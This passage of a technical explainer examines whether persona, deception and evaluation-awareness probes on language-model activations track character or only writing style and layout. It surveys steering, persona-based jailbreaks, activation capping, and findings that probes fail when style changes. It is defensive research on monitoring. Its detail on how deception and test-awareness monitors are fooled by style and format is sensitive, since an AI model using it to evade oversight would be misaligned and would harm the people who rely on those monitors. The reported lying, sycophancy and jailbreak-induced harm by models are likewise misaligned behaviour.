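# Separating persona change from style, speaker role and output channel in language-model probes

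## What a persona probe measures

A persona probe measures what sort of character a language model is playing, using the numbers the model computes as it reads or writes a text. Researchers score the text by comparing these numbers with a pattern taken from examples of a character. They use the scores to notice when a chatbot is becoming sycophantic, hostile or strange during a conversation or during training. Characters also differ in how they write, so a score can change when only the writing style has changed.

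### From tokens to a score

A language model treats text as a sequence of tokens, each a word or a piece of one, and passes every token through a stack of layers. Qwen 3 32B has 64 layers and Llama 3.3 70B has 80; both are openly available models that come up often below. At each layer, the token has an activation, which is a vector of thousands of numbers. In this literature, activations usually come from the residual stream, the running sum that each layer reads and adds to. A token's activation carries information about the token itself, the text so far and what the model is likely to write next.

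A probe is a simple function that maps an activation to a score or a label, and most persona probes are linear. A linear probe multiplies each number in the activation $h$ by the matching number in a fixed direction $v$ and adds up the results:

$$s = \langle h, v\rangle = h_1v_1 + h_2v_2 + \dots + h_dv_d$$

Geometrically, this is a projection. If $v$ has length one, $s$ is the distance that $h$ extends along $v$. Otherwise, that distance is multiplied by the length of $v$. *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (2026), a study that steers models on gambling tasks, notes that the raw lengths of such directions vary more than a hundredfold from layer to layer. Comparing scores from different layers therefore tells us little unless they are rescaled first.

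Because projection is linear, projecting a response's average activation gives the same score as averaging the scores of its tokens. Every token therefore counts equally towards the score, including those in headings, pleasantries and bullet points.

A successful probe shows that some property can be decoded from the activations. As *Representational Control* also points out, this doesn't show that the model's behaviour depends on that property. Testing that requires an intervention, usually steering, which means adding a multiple of $v$ to the activations while the model writes and observing what changes.

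### Building a persona vector

Chen, Arditi and colleagues introduced persona vectors in 2025. Anthropic's announcement of the work, *Persona vectors* (2025), describes the vector as the difference in neural activity between responses that exhibit a trait and responses that do not. Their pipeline needs only a trait's name and a plain-language description. They studied mainly evil, sycophancy and hallucination (making up facts), but also politeness, apathy, humour and optimism, in two open models of seven and eight billion parameters.

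*Neural Transparency* (2025), which built vectors of this kind for a smaller Llama model, gives the steps with their numbers:

1. A separate language model writes five pairs of system prompts, the standing instructions at the head of a conversation. One prompt in each pair asks for the trait and the other asks for its opposite.
2. The same helper writes 40 questions about situations in which the trait could show. Every question goes with every prompt.
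3. The model under study answers all the combinations, which makes 400 responses.
4. A judge, again a language model, rates each response. The researchers keep the responses to trait prompts that score above 50 and the responses to opposite prompts that score below 50.
5. They take the activations at each layer and average them over the tokens of each response.
6. They average over the kept responses on each side and subtract one mean from the other.

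In symbols, with $a_i$ for the averaged activation of response $i$ at some layer, $P$ for the kept trait responses and $N$ for the kept opposite ones:

$$v = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{i\in P} a_i \;-\; \frac{1}{|N|}\sum_{j\in N} a_j$$

To score a new response, a researcher averages its activations at the same layer and projects the average onto $v$.

Groups build these vectors differently, and some of the differences affect what the vectors capture. Sun and Zhang (2026), in *Persona Vectors in Games*, built a vector for altruism from 50 moral dilemmas, keeping a question only if its altruistic answer scored at least 50 and its selfish answer scored below 50. Each remaining dilemma therefore appears on both the altruistic and selfish sides, so its subject matter cancels in the subtraction. When the two sides are filtered separately, as in *Neural Transparency*, a question can remain on only one side,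 which adds a little of its topic to the vector. *Persona Matters* (2026) requires a score of 50 for coherence as well as for the trait, and lists three choices of activations: the average over the prompt, the average over the response, or those at the last token of the prompt. Its experiments use the response average, so the wording of the response directly affects the vector.

Steering experiments suggest that vectors built this way influence behaviour. Anthropic reports that a model starts to talk about unethical acts when steered with the "evil" vector and flatters the user when steered with the sycophancy vector. Sun and Zhang had Qwen 2.5-7B play the Dictator Game, in which a player divides $100 with a stranger who has no say in the split. The model gave away $15 on average without steering and up to $55 as the strength of steering with the altruism vector increased.

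### The Assistant Axis

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) applied the method to whole characters, chiefly the helpful assistant that developers train chat models to play. They studied Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They used Claude Sonnet 4 to help create 275 roles, from editor and gamer to ghost and leviathan, with five system prompts for each. Each model answered the same 240 questions under each prompt, such as "How do you view people who take credit for others' work?", giving 1,200 responses per role. They collected another 1,200 responses from each model as itself, using four bland system prompts, such as "Respond as yourself", and no system prompt at all.

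GPT-4.1-mini sorted the responses to role prompts into those fully in character, those that showed some of the role but in which the model still called itself an AI, and those with no role-play. When a role had at least ten responses in one of the two role-playing categories, Lu and colleagues averaged the middle-layer activations over the response tokens to get a role vector. This gave 377 to 463 vectors per model.

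They then ran principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. The leading component sorted the roles in nearly the same way in all three models, with bards, ghosts and tricksters at one end and evaluators, reviewers and consultants at the other. The model's default activation sat almost at the consultants' extreme, within 0.03 of the edge on a scale where the whole range of roles is one. On the other leading components it sat somewhere in the middle. This suggested a simpler definition, which they adopted:

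$$\text{Assistant Axis} = \text{mean default activation} - \text{mean of the fully role-playing vectors}$$

The axis and the leading component point in broadly the same direction, with a cosine similarity above 0.71 at the middle layer (where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle). Lu and colleagues recommend the subtraction because the leading component may not mean the same thing in every model, and apparently did not in Llama 3.1 70B. They treat the projection onto the axis as a measure of how far the model's current persona is from its trained default.

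One steering test used 50 roles near the assistant end, such as lawyer and debugger. An unsteered model usually plays these roles while still saying it is an AI. When steered moderately away from the assistant end, the models began to adopt the roles fully. Qwen was the most likely to invent a human life, and as an economist it claimed to have been born in São Paulo. Gemma more often took on nonhuman identities, and Llama did both equally often. Stronger steering made the models write in mystical, theatrical prose.

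Steering in the other direction, towards the assistant end, made the models harder to jailbreak. Lu and colleagues used 1,100 persona-based jailbreaks, prompts designed to get a model to do harm by casting it as a character who would. These succeeded between 65.3% and 88.5% of the time without steering, and steering lowered the rate significantly. A gentler intervention, activation capping, changes activations only when their projection falls below a set floor, raising it to that floor. According to the paper, capping cut harmful responses by nearly 60% with no loss on tests of ability. Anthropic's own summary gives the reduction as roughly half.

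Lu and colleagues also tracked the score through simulated conversations in which another language model played the user. The score stayed near the assistant end in coding conversations, but moved away from it in all three models when the conversation resembled therapy or turned to philosophical questions about the nature of AI. To see what drove the score, they converted about 15,000 user messages into embeddings, which are vectors that summarise what a text means, and fitted a ridge regression (linear regression with a penalty on large coefficients) to predict the score of each reply from the user's message. The messages accounted for 53% to 77% of the variance in the reply's score, but only about 10% of the variance in how far the score had moved since the previous reply. The model's position on the axis therefore seems to depend mostly on the user's latest message.

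Scores tended to be low when users pressed the model to reflect on its own workings, demanded accounts of inner experience ("what the air tastes like when the tokens run out"), asked for writing in a particular voice, or disclosed something painful about themselves. They tended to be high when users asked for checklists, technical explanations, edits or how-to advice.

### Why a lower score is ambiguous

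These results may show the model slipping out of character under emotional or philosophical pressure, as Lu and colleagues believe, but they could also reflect differences in how replies to each kind of message are written. A request for a QA checklist calls for a list, while a message from someone whose hands shook at a pottery class calls for no bullet points, more short sentences and frequent use of "you". A model with the same dispositions throughout would still write these two replies differently. An embedding of the user's message predicts the wording and layout of the reply as well as it predicts anything about character, so a high R² doesn't show which of them the score was following.

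The same difficulty goes back to the construction of the vector. Suppose, as a simplification, that the mean activation of a set of responses is a sum of a part for their subject matter $c$, a part for the dispositions on display $p$ and a part for the way of writing $y$. Shared questions give both sides the same $c$, so it cancels:

$$v = (c + p_+ + y_+) - (c + p_- + y_-) = (p_+ - p_-) + (y_+ - y_-)$$

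The recipe does not ensure that $y$ cancels. If the characters on one side write at greater length, with more metaphor and fewer lists, the vector includes that difference in style. Any later text that shifts in style the same way then changes the probe's score, regardless of who is supposed to be speaking.

Some of the contrast in wording comes from the instructions. The template that Lu and colleagues used for their trait vectors includes an example pair of prompts for the trait "impolite", one of which contains the words "Do not soften your language". Politeness and humour are also hard to separate from ways of writing. The judge adds to the contrast by counting a response as fully in character when it does not mention being an AI or gives the speaker another name. This screens the phrase "as an AI" out of the role-playing side of the Assistant Axis, while default responses are free to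 use it. *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution* (2026) finds that responses written under a persona are systematically longer than responses without one, with the largest difference in the Qwen family.

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu and colleagues also took the responses that the chat version of Gemma had written in character, ran them through the base version, which has had no training as an assistant, and rebuilt the vectors from the base model's activations. Each role vector had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its counterpart from the chat model. Mean activations tend to be similar anyway because they share a large common part, so the three leading components, computed after subtracting the average role, give a more informative comparison. Their similarities were 0.93, 0.87 and 0.83. Lu and colleagues conclude that models probably inherit these axes from pretraining.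 The result also shows that a model can produce the vectors while processing text it did not write. The similarities are consistent with the base model representing the kind of person who would write the text, but also with it representing little more than that person's diction.

The theatrical prose is the most striking effect of steering and the hardest to interpret. In one of the paper's samples, Gemma plays a facilitator and is asked where it came from. The unsteered model answered that it was a large language model made by a team at Google DeepMind, while the steered model called itself "the echo of a thousand silences yearning to be bridged". Lu and colleagues classify such replies as a "mystical" persona. Their judge's instructions define that category largely by a theatrical, metaphorical or esoteric style, so a change of style is enough to count as a change of persona.

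The ornate text has at least three possible explanations. The axis may contain a plain-to-ornate direction, since the average it subtracts includes bards, ghosts and prophets, and steering strongly along that direction produces ornate text. The model may instead be enacting a mystic, and mystics talk like that. Or any strong push may take the activations outside their normal range and degrade the language in this particular way. Sun and Zhang's results support the third explanation, because extreme settings of their altruism vector also produced grandiose language, along with occasional switches between English and Chinese, and altruism has no obvious connection with prophets. All three probably contribute. The milder steering results are better evidence for a change of character, because the model invented birthplaces and careers at strengths too low to produce ornate prose, and a claim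 about where someone was born concerns identity rather than style.

Sun and Zhang also report a case in which a model's tone did not match its behavior. They steered the model with a forgiveness vector and had it play a Trust Game, in which it decided how much money to send to a partner who had betrayed it before. As they increased the steering strength, the judge rated the replies as more forgiving, but the model sent less money. It wrote warmly about rebuilding confidence and recommended a cautious $30 or so as a first step. The judge that filters responses for a persona vector could presumably also mistake forgiving language for forgiving behavior.

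The score changes with language, which is about the largest change in wording there is. In *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026) rebuilt the axis for Qwen3-32B in 31 languages, using 30 of the roles and 50 of the questions. The axes' cosine similarity with the English one ranges from 0.378 for Swahili to 0.911 for Spanish, compared with 0.969 between two separate English runs. With no system prompt or requested role, the model's default state scored lower on the English axis in all 30 other languages than in English. Only English scored above the activation-capping floor, which was calibrated on English. Yoo and colleagues conclude that the model has no single assistant representation across languages. They have some behavioural evidence, though the effect is small: steering away from the assistant along a language's own axis raised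 the rate of harmful answers by 2.1 percentage points more than steering along the English one. Another possibility is that the English axis partly measures how closely a text resembles fluent English assistant prose. In their analysis of the vocabulary the axes favour, nouns of assistance such as "recommendations" appeared at the assistant end, and Chinese literary terms dominated the other.

The scores appear to measure more than style. Anthropic found that a persona vector becomes active before the response begins, when there is no response text whose style it could register (although the system prompt is already there, and the model may already be preparing a way of writing). Lu and colleagues gave Qwen role prompts in one turn and harmful requests in the next, and the score in the first turn correlated with the rate of harmful answers in the second at between 0.39 and 0.52. Prose style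 alone would not obviously predict that. The correlation is moderate, however, and has exceptions. An angel and a demon are about equally far from the assistant along the axis, although the demon is much more willing to help with a crime, so distance along the axis does not distinguish their values.

### Four things that can move the score

To sort out such cases it helps to have separate names for what might have changed.

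*Persona* is the character a model is enacting, meaning the dispositions and values that hold across topics and writing styles. For example, *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) contrasts "a writer who gives dangerously reckless and harmful guidance" with one who gives careful and helpful guidance, in otherwise identical sentences. The reckless writer is reckless about both medicine and money, whether in a formal letter or a text message.

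*Style* is how a text is written, including its register, wording, length and layout, but not what its speaker is disposed to do. The same work contrasts styles using pairs such as formal and casual, or terse and florid. If a doctor gives sound advice in two clipped sentences and then repeats it in two flowery paragraphs, only the style has changed.

*Speaker role* is the role a token's text is assigned in the conversation format: system, user, assistant or tool. "I haven't slept in three days" is a plea for help when a user writes it, but a claim to have a body when the assistant does. An average over the whole conversation mixes the two roles, which is one reason Lu and colleagues average over response tokens alone.

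A token's *channel* is the stream of the model's output it belongs to: reasoning, final answer or tool call. When working through a sum, a model may write "wait, that's wrong, carry the 3" in its reasoning and then give a polished sentence as its answer. Lu and colleagues switched off Qwen's thinking mode, so their axis was built without any reasoning text, and its scale isn't calibrated for it.

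With these names, the change in a score between two conditions can go down as a sum:

$$\Delta s = \Delta_{\text{persona}} + \Delta_{\text{style}} + \Delta_{\text{role}} + \Delta_{\text{channel}} + \text{interactions} + \text{noise}$$

Each of the first four terms is the change that would follow from altering that factor alone and leaving the others where they were. An interaction is whatever is left over when two or more change together. Some made-up scores show how this works for persona and style:

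| | Plain prose | Ornate prose |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Default assistant | 10 | 7 |
| In character | 8 | 3 |

Going from the default assistant in plain prose to a character in ornate prose lowers the score from 10 to 3. Changing only the persona lowers it by 2, and changing only the style lowers it by 3. The remaining 2 points of the drop appear only when both change. A researcher who sees only the 10 and the 3 can't tell how much of the drop comes from each source. Anyone comparing default responses with role-played ones is in roughly the same position, because hardly anyone collects the other two combinations, the default assistant in ornate prose and the character in plain prose.

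This additive form assumes that interactions between the factors are small enough to ignore, which is a fairly strong assumption. The projection is linear in the activation, but the layers that produce the activation are nonlinear, so the activation is not a linear function of persona or style. The list may also omit factors, such as topic when the questions differ. The factors are not fully independent either, because only the model's own output has channels, so no user message can serve as a comparison for reasoning text.

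The hardest problem with the sum is that persona and style may not be separate causes. *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution* treats response length as a mediator of the persona instruction's effect, because the instruction made the response longer. If that is right, the part of a score change that comes through length belongs to the persona change, and a researcher who subtracts it as contamination removes part of what they set out to measure.

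## Testing whether a score follows style

A researcher can test directly how much of a score follows style by collecting the two combinations that are usually missing, the default assistant writing in the character's style and the character writing in the assistant's. The researcher can then change either persona or style while holding the other fixed, and compare how much the score changes in each case.

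### Crossing persona with style

A comparison that combines every level of one factor with every level of another is a factorial design. Two personas and two styles make four cells. In this invented example, a chatbot's persona score dropped after a customer rewrote its system prompt to make it cold and to make it talk like a pirate. A researcher puts the same questions to all four combinations and averages the scores in each cell:

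| | Plain prose | Pirate speech |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Default persona | 2.0 | 0.8 |
| Cold persona | 1.2 | 0.1 |

The score drop that worried the researcher, from the top left cell to the bottom right, is 1.9. Both persona and style changed between those cells, so the comparison is confounded. The other two cells let us estimate each effect separately. Making the persona cold lowers the score by 0.8 in plain prose and 0.7 in pirate speech, an average of 0.75. Switching to pirate speech lowers it by 1.2 for the default persona and 1.1 for the cold one, an average of 1.15. Style therefore accounts for about 60% of the drop.

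The two averages add up to −1.9, and this is not luck. With $a$ and $b$ for the default persona in plain prose and pirate speech, and $c$ and $d$ for the cold persona in the same two styles:

$$\underbrace{\tfrac{1}{2}\big[(c-a)+(d-b)\big]}_{\text{persona}} + \underbrace{\tfrac{1}{2}\big[(b-a)+(d-c)\big]}_{\text{style}} = d-a$$

This holds for any four numbers, so a tidy total is no evidence that persona and style act independently.

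Confounding can also reverse the apparent sign of an effect. If the old prompt had asked only for pirate speech and the new one only for coldness, the researcher would have compared 0.8 with 1.2 and concluded that coldness raises the score.

Filling the cells is harder than the arithmetic. A pirate is a character as well as a way of talking, so a model told to talk like one may also become greedy or quarrelsome, and the style column would then include a change of persona. "Terse" and "formal" probably carry less of this. The model also has to follow the style instruction equally well in both rows. If it drops most of the pirate speech when given the cold persona, the bottom right cell isn't really pirate speech. It is worth having someone rate the style and the trait separately in every cell before trusting the averages.

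Fiction provides some natural examples of the missing cells. *Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs* (2026) uses a probe to score fictional characters from their dialogue and compares the scores with human ratings. For Michael Corleone, the two correlate at 0.77 across 195 traits. The probe does worse when a character's way of speaking doesn't match their personality. People rate Little John as a warm companion, but the probe scores him as cold and self-interested because his lines are blunt. Denny Crane, an absent-minded lawyer in decline, scores as focused and precise because he talks confidently.

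Style will probably affect even a good probe's score somewhat. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* measured an overlap of 0.182 between the activation directions that its persona contrasts share and those that its style contrasts share, compared with about 0.0016 for random directions. The aim is therefore to find out how large the style effect is compared with the persona effect.

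### Reading an interaction

In the pirate example, coldness changes the score by −0.8 in plain prose and −0.7 in pirate speech. The interaction is the difference between these, +0.1, so coldness lowers the score slightly less in pirate speech.

Whether an interaction of +0.1 can be distinguished from zero depends on the noise. Suppose that scores within each cell have a standard deviation of 0.5 and that each cell has 100 independent responses. The average persona and style effects then each have a standard error of 0.05, because each is the average of two differences. The interaction is the difference between two differences, so its standard error is 0.10. An interaction of +0.1 is therefore compatible with zero, while −0.75 and −1.15 are many standard errors away from it. Measuring the interaction as precisely as the average effects would take four times as many responses. Since every question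 appears in all four cells, it also makes sense to compute the effects for each question and then average them, so that differences between questions don't add to the noise.

Interactions depend on the scale as well. *Modeling the link between the plausibility of statements and the truth effect*, a psychology paper, points out that two factors can be additive on one scale and interact on another. The logistic function, which a probe applies when it reports a probability, turns the four scores above into 0.88, 0.69, 0.77 and 0.52, reading across the table. Coldness then lowers the probability by about 11 percentage points in plain prose and about 16 in pirate speech, whereas on the raw scale its effect was slightly smaller in pirate speech.

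According to *Additive and multiplicative probabilistic models of infant looking times*, a rescaling that preserves the order of the scores can remove an interaction only when the lines on its graph do not cross. Suppose the cold pirate had scored 1.0 instead of 0.1. Coldness would then lower the score in plain prose and raise it in pirate speech, and no such rescaling could give the two effects the same sign. The average persona effect would be −0.3, which matches the effect in neither style. A researcher who finds this should report the two effects separately and not state what share of a shift is due to persona.

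### Layout in evaluation-awareness probes

The clearest published example of the design concerns a different property, evaluation awareness, which is a model's ability to tell a test from ordinary use. Researchers had trained probes to separate benchmark questions from users' chat messages, and treated their success as evidence that models represent being tested. Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, pointed out that benchmark questions also look different from chat messages, and crossed the two factors:

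- **Evaluation, benchmark format:** questions from three standard tests, MMLU, ARC and GSM8K.
- **Deployment, casual format:** the first message of real chats in the ShareGPT collection.
- **Evaluation, casual format:** the first turn of dialogues from MuTual, a test of reasoning about conversation.
- **Deployment, benchmark format:** ShareGPT messages that another model, DeepSeek-V3, had rewritten as multiple-choice questions or structured word problems.

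A probe could have used length as a shortcut, because the benchmark questions had a median of 248 characters and the raw ShareGPT messages had a median of 113. Devbunova therefore divided the benchmark questions into 30 bands by length and drew the same number of ShareGPT messages from each, which left 1,076 prompts on each side. During the rewriting, DeepSeek-V3 sometimes filled in an "Answer:" field, and Devbunova removed these answers. The ordinary probe classed 55–70% of the multiple-choice rewrites as evaluation before the clean-up and 94–95% afterwards, so the stray answers had been hiding part of the effect.

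The probes were logistic regressions on the activations of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct at the last token of the prompt. Devbunova trained one kind in the usual way, on benchmark questions against casual chats. For the other, the paired probe, she pooled all four cells, so that format no longer predicted the label. At layer 24, the probes classed these shares of prompts as evaluation:

| Prompts | Usual training | Paired training |
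| --- | --- | --- |
| Evaluation, benchmark format | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Evaluation, casual format | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Deployment, casual format | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Deployment, benchmark format | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The usual probe's predictions depend almost entirely on format. They are nearly all correct in the two cells it was trained on and nearly all wrong in the other two. Paired training reduces the false-positive rate on reformatted deployment prompts from 94.5% to 7.2%. Results are similar at other layers.

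Devbunova also had DeepSeek-V3 rewrite the chat messages in a formal, impersonal register without changing their structure. The usual probe classed about 0% of these as evaluation, the same as the originals. When the rewrite had both the academic register and the benchmark layout, the figure was 88–91%, slightly below the 94–95% for layout alone. Layout therefore accounted for nearly all of the effect and register for almost none. Layout and register need separate tests, because someone who tested only the academic rewrite would have concluded that style didn't affect the probe.

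The labels are open to objection. A chat message rewritten with options A to D is an exam question by any ordinary standard, and nothing in the prompt indicates that it came from ShareGPT. Calling it deployment defines the context by the prompt's source. Even so, the result counts against the usual probe, because changing the layout alone reversed its output. The probe's accuracy on benchmarks is therefore weak evidence that the model represents anything more than layout.

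### Whether the paired probe learned the datasets

The paired probe's success is harder to interpret because Devbunova tested it on a random 20% of the same pool that supplied its training data, and all the casual evaluation prompts came from MuTual. A probe that had only learned to label MuTual, MMLU, ARC and GSM8K as evaluation and ShareGPT as deployment would do very well on this test. The rewritten prompts might still contain ShareGPT's topics or DeepSeek-V3's phrasing. Length could also be a cue, because the MuTual turns are shorter and the length matching covered only the original two cells.

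The 100% score on MuTual also looks suspicious because the opening line of a dialogue, with the rest of the exercise removed, contains little to suggest a test. Devbunova calls this cell a proxy. A probe that labels every one of these opening lines as evaluation is more likely detecting their source than signs of a test.

Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, trained probes to detect malicious prompts using 18 datasets, and found that a classifier could identify a prompt's dataset from raw activations 89% of the time. Fomin measured the probes by AUROC, the chance that a probe scores a random malicious prompt above a random benign one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. On the same Llama model that Devbunova used, AUROC was 0.996 when training and test prompts came from the same datasets and 0.912 when Fomin left whole datasets out of training. Eleven of the datasets were entirely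 malicious or entirely benign, so for those, identifying the dataset was enough to get the label, but the gap remained among the datasets that contained both kinds of prompt.

Leaving out a source would be the natural check on the paired probe. This is impossible for MuTual, because it is the only source of casual evaluation prompts in the training data. The design needs at least two sources in each cell to allow this check.

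*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues, 2026) used Devbunova's prompts to test probes trained on a separate set of contrasting prompts, in ten Gemma models. AUROC ranged from 0.631 to 0.752 at the best layer, though picking the best of several dozen layers inflates the result. Averaged over layers, it ranged from 0.459 to 0.601, close to chance. The models and the way of building the probe differ from Devbunova's, so the results are only loosely comparable. I would conclude only that some information about context may survive the change of format, but much less than the paired probe's near-perfect scores suggest.

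Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, built their direction from 16 pairs of prompts with contrasts such as "You are talking to a real user" and "You are talking to an AI evaluator", which leaves little room for benchmark layout to influence it. The direction separated real chats from MASK, a benchmark for honesty, with an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer in all six models. But chats and MASK questions differ in layout and source as well as in context, so this test doesn't isolate context. A factorial test set is therefore useful even for a probe with carefully matched training data.

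### Deception probes in eight writing styles

*Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (Kumar, 2026) changed how the model wrote, which is closer to the problem with persona scores than Devbunova's changes to what the model read. The probes were meant to detect lying in Gemma 3 models with 1, 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters. Kumar gave each model 1,000 factual questions twice, instructing it to answer honestly the first time and falsely the second, and trained a logistic regression on the activation at the last token of the response. On new examples in ordinary prose, AUROC was at least 0.998 for every model.

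Kumar then added a style to both instructions, such as "Respond entirely in the style of a pirate", and collected 200 honest and 200 deceptive responses per style from each model. The probes, still trained only on ordinary prose, scored as follows:

| Style | 1B | 4B | 12B | 27B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No added style | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.993 |
| Pirate | 0.499 | 0.862 | 0.672 | 0.544 |
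| Shakespearean | 0.657 | 0.865 | 0.643 | 0.534 |
| Childlike | 0.727 | 0.675 | 0.568 | 0.441 |
| Formal academic | 0.820 | 0.771 | 0.638 | 0.482 |
| Slang | 0.681 | 0.823 | 0.592 | 0.476 |
| Robotic | 0.618 | 0.542 | 0.579 | 0.429 |
| Poetic | 0.667 | 0.785 | 0.613 | 0.487 |
| Sarcastic | 0.547 | 0.747 | 0.566 | 0.489 |
| Mean of the eight | 0.652 | 0.759 | 0.609 | 0.485 |

The 27B probe performs no better than chance in any style. Kumar attributes this to larger models following style instructions more faithfully, which overwrites the small differences in wording that the probe relied on.

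Unlike Devbunova's percentages, these AUROCs compare honest with deceptive text within each style, for example honest pirates with deceptive pirates. If pirate speech lowered every score by 1.15, the ranking would stay the same and so would the AUROC. The table therefore shows only interactions, meaning changes in how well the probe tells honest from deceptive text as the style changes. Devbunova's false positive rate uses a fixed cut-off, so it is sensitive to a uniform shift. The probe in the invented persona example would pass Kumar's test, since the gap between default and cold barely changes, but it would still give a false positive whenever a friendly model talked like a pirate. Anyone who tracks a persona score over a conversation therefore needs both measurements.

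Kumar next trained new probes for the 4B and 27B models on the ordinary data plus four of the styles (pirate, formal academic, robotic and poetic) and tested them on the four held-out styles. The mean AUROC was 0.979 for the 4B model and 0.983 for the 27B model. Sarcasm was the hardest style, at 0.937 and 0.932, perhaps because sarcastic speakers often don't mean what they say.

Training on varied styles instead of only ordinary prose improved the probe's result on the held-out styles by about 0.06 in both models, from 0.921 to 0.983 for the 27B model and from 0.916 to 0.979 for the 4B model. Kumar also switched the 27B model from layer 27 to layer 34 for this second experiment, so the varied training doesn't account for the whole difference between the 0.485 in the table and 0.983.

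Most of the apparent recovery must come from something else. Kumar attributes the change in the 27B baseline to the new layer. But the 4B baseline also changed between the experiments, rising from 0.542 to 0.993 in the robotic style, and the 27B model's new layer can't explain that. I therefore put little weight on the claim that bigger models have more fragile probes. The finding that training on four styles helps with four others is firmer, because both probes in that comparison used the same layer and the same test responses.

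Between 29% and 41% of the responses labelled deceptive contained the correct answer, because the model had failed to lie when told to. The probes did just as well on these as on the successful lies (0.999 and 0.998 for the 4B model, 0.998 and 1.000 for the 27B model). The probes are probably detecting that the model has been told to deceive, an explanation Kumar also favours. Adding styles to the training data can't separate the instruction from the deception, because the two occur together in every style. Persona experiments have the same problem when the prompt asking for coldness is still in the context while the researcher records the activations.

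### What the words alone can predict

Before running a crossed experiment, a researcher can do an easier check by training a classifier on the text alone, without the activations, and seeing how well it predicts the same labels. The usual choice is logistic regression on TF-IDF features, which count the words in a text and give more weight to those that are rare across the collection. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) treats a probe as evidence of information inside the model only to the extent that the probe beats the strongest such baseline. Its baselines include features such as length, digits, commas and capitalised words.

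In *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026), a classifier using only word counts identified sycophantic responses from Gemma-3-12B with an AUROC of 0.97 on factual questions and 0.91 on opinions, only 0.01–0.03 below the activation probe. A near-perfect probe score for Gemma is therefore weak evidence that the probe detects anything beyond vocabulary. For Llama-3.1-8B, the gap was 0.03–0.08. By contrast, *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) found that a word-count classifier did much worse than the activation probe at identifying high-stakes conversations in the evaluation datasets.

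Kumar reports that the gap between the deception probe's score and a TF-IDF baseline rises from 0.442 for the 1B model to 0.522 for the 27B model. Subtracting the gaps from the probes' scores gives baselines of about 0.56, 0.55, 0.49 and 0.48, from the smallest model to the largest. Word counts therefore carried almost no information about who was lying, and the increase in the gap mostly reflects a baseline varying around chance. Kumar concedes that a baseline below 0.5 inflates the gap. I don't think the increase shows that larger models represent deception more abstractly.

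The same baseline would have missed the fragility that the eight styles exposed. A low score from a classifier that uses word counts rules out simple differences in vocabulary, but sentence structure, hedging or tone could still explain the probe's score. If the classifier is given only the response, the instruction in the prompt could also explain it, because the model processed the prompt too.

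A high score from a text classifier is also hard to interpret for persona, because a good persona label should be partly predictable from words. A cold persona, for example, will tend to say cold things. A more useful comparison is to train both the text classifier and the probe on plain prose and test both on pirate speech. If the classifier's accuracy drops sharply and the probe's stays high, the probe is using something less tied to wording. If both drop, the simplest explanation is that they relied on the same surface features.

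### Applying the test to a persona score

Devbunova studied the context of a prompt and Kumar studied instructed lying. Neither measured persona, so their figures don't show how much of a given persona score is style. The finding that layout matters and register doesn't doesn't show this either, because it comes from one probe trained on multiple-choice questions. A vector built from roles such as bards and ghosts could easily show the reverse. Register did matter in Kumar, where a formal academic style took the 27B deception probe to 0.482.

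The design carries over to persona scores, as does the warning that a probe can score almost perfectly on matched data and fail when the style changes. A reasonable version would cross two personas with two registers and two layouts, making eight cells. Each cell should use the same 100 questions, for a total of 800 responses. The researcher should report the persona effect within each style and the shift that each style causes on its own.

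Training on varied styles carries over less completely to persona vectors. If both sides of a persona vector $v$ contain the same mixture of styles, the style term $y$ cancels in the subtraction and leaves only the persona difference, but the score can still respond to style. A switch from plain prose to pirate speech changes the score by $\langle y_{\text{pirate}} - y_{\text{plain}},\, v\rangle$, which is zero only if the style change is at right angles to the persona difference. Kumar's probes used logistic regression, which fits weights to predict the label, so training on styles that vary a lot but don't predict the label discourages weights that respond to style. Subtracting two averages doesn't have this effect. A persona vector built from eight styles may therefore remain more sensitive to style than Kumar's results suggest, and it needs testing on styles not used to build it. Testing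 on held-out personas only shows whether the vector generalises to new characters.

The gap that Lu and colleagues found between coding and therapy-like conversations would be a good place to start. Their comparison lacks two conditions, one in which the model answers coding questions in short, intimate sentences with no bullet points, and one in which it answers a distressed user with a numbered checklist. If the coding score falls nearly as far as the therapy score did, style is enough to produce most of the drift. If the coding score hardly moves and the checklist replies still score low, style is a poor explanation and the case for a change of persona is much stronger.

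## Changing the described speaker while keeping the words fixed

A factorial design relies on the model to follow the style instruction equally well for every persona. Contrastive teacher forcing avoids this reliance. The researcher gives the model the same reply after two different descriptions of the speaker and compares the activations.

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, a 2026 preprint by Mohammed Suhail B Nadaf, uses this method on a single model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. It studies emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on narrow bad data, such as risky financial advice, starts giving harmful answers on unrelated subjects. One explanation is that the training changes the model's estimate of what kind of author it is writing as. To test this, Nadaf needed activation directions that represented an author's character, not just the author's writing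 style.

### Reading one reply twice

For a single question, the procedure is as follows:

1. The model answers under a neutral system prompt, which asks for a direct and concise answer and describes no speaker. It takes the most likely token at every step, so the answer involves no random sampling.
2. The researcher runs the model over a system prompt that describes the speaker one way, then the question, then the fixed answer. The model computes activations for the answer's tokens but doesn't choose them, which is what "teacher forcing" means.
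3. The researcher does the same with the opposite description.
4. A program checks that the answer has identical token identifiers in both passes, by comparing a hash (a short fingerprint) of the two lists. Comparing the visible text isn't enough, because a tokeniser can split the same characters in more than one way.
5. At each layer, the researcher averages the activations over the answer's tokens in each pass and subtracts one average from the other.

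For question $p$ and layer $\ell$, this gives a difference vector:

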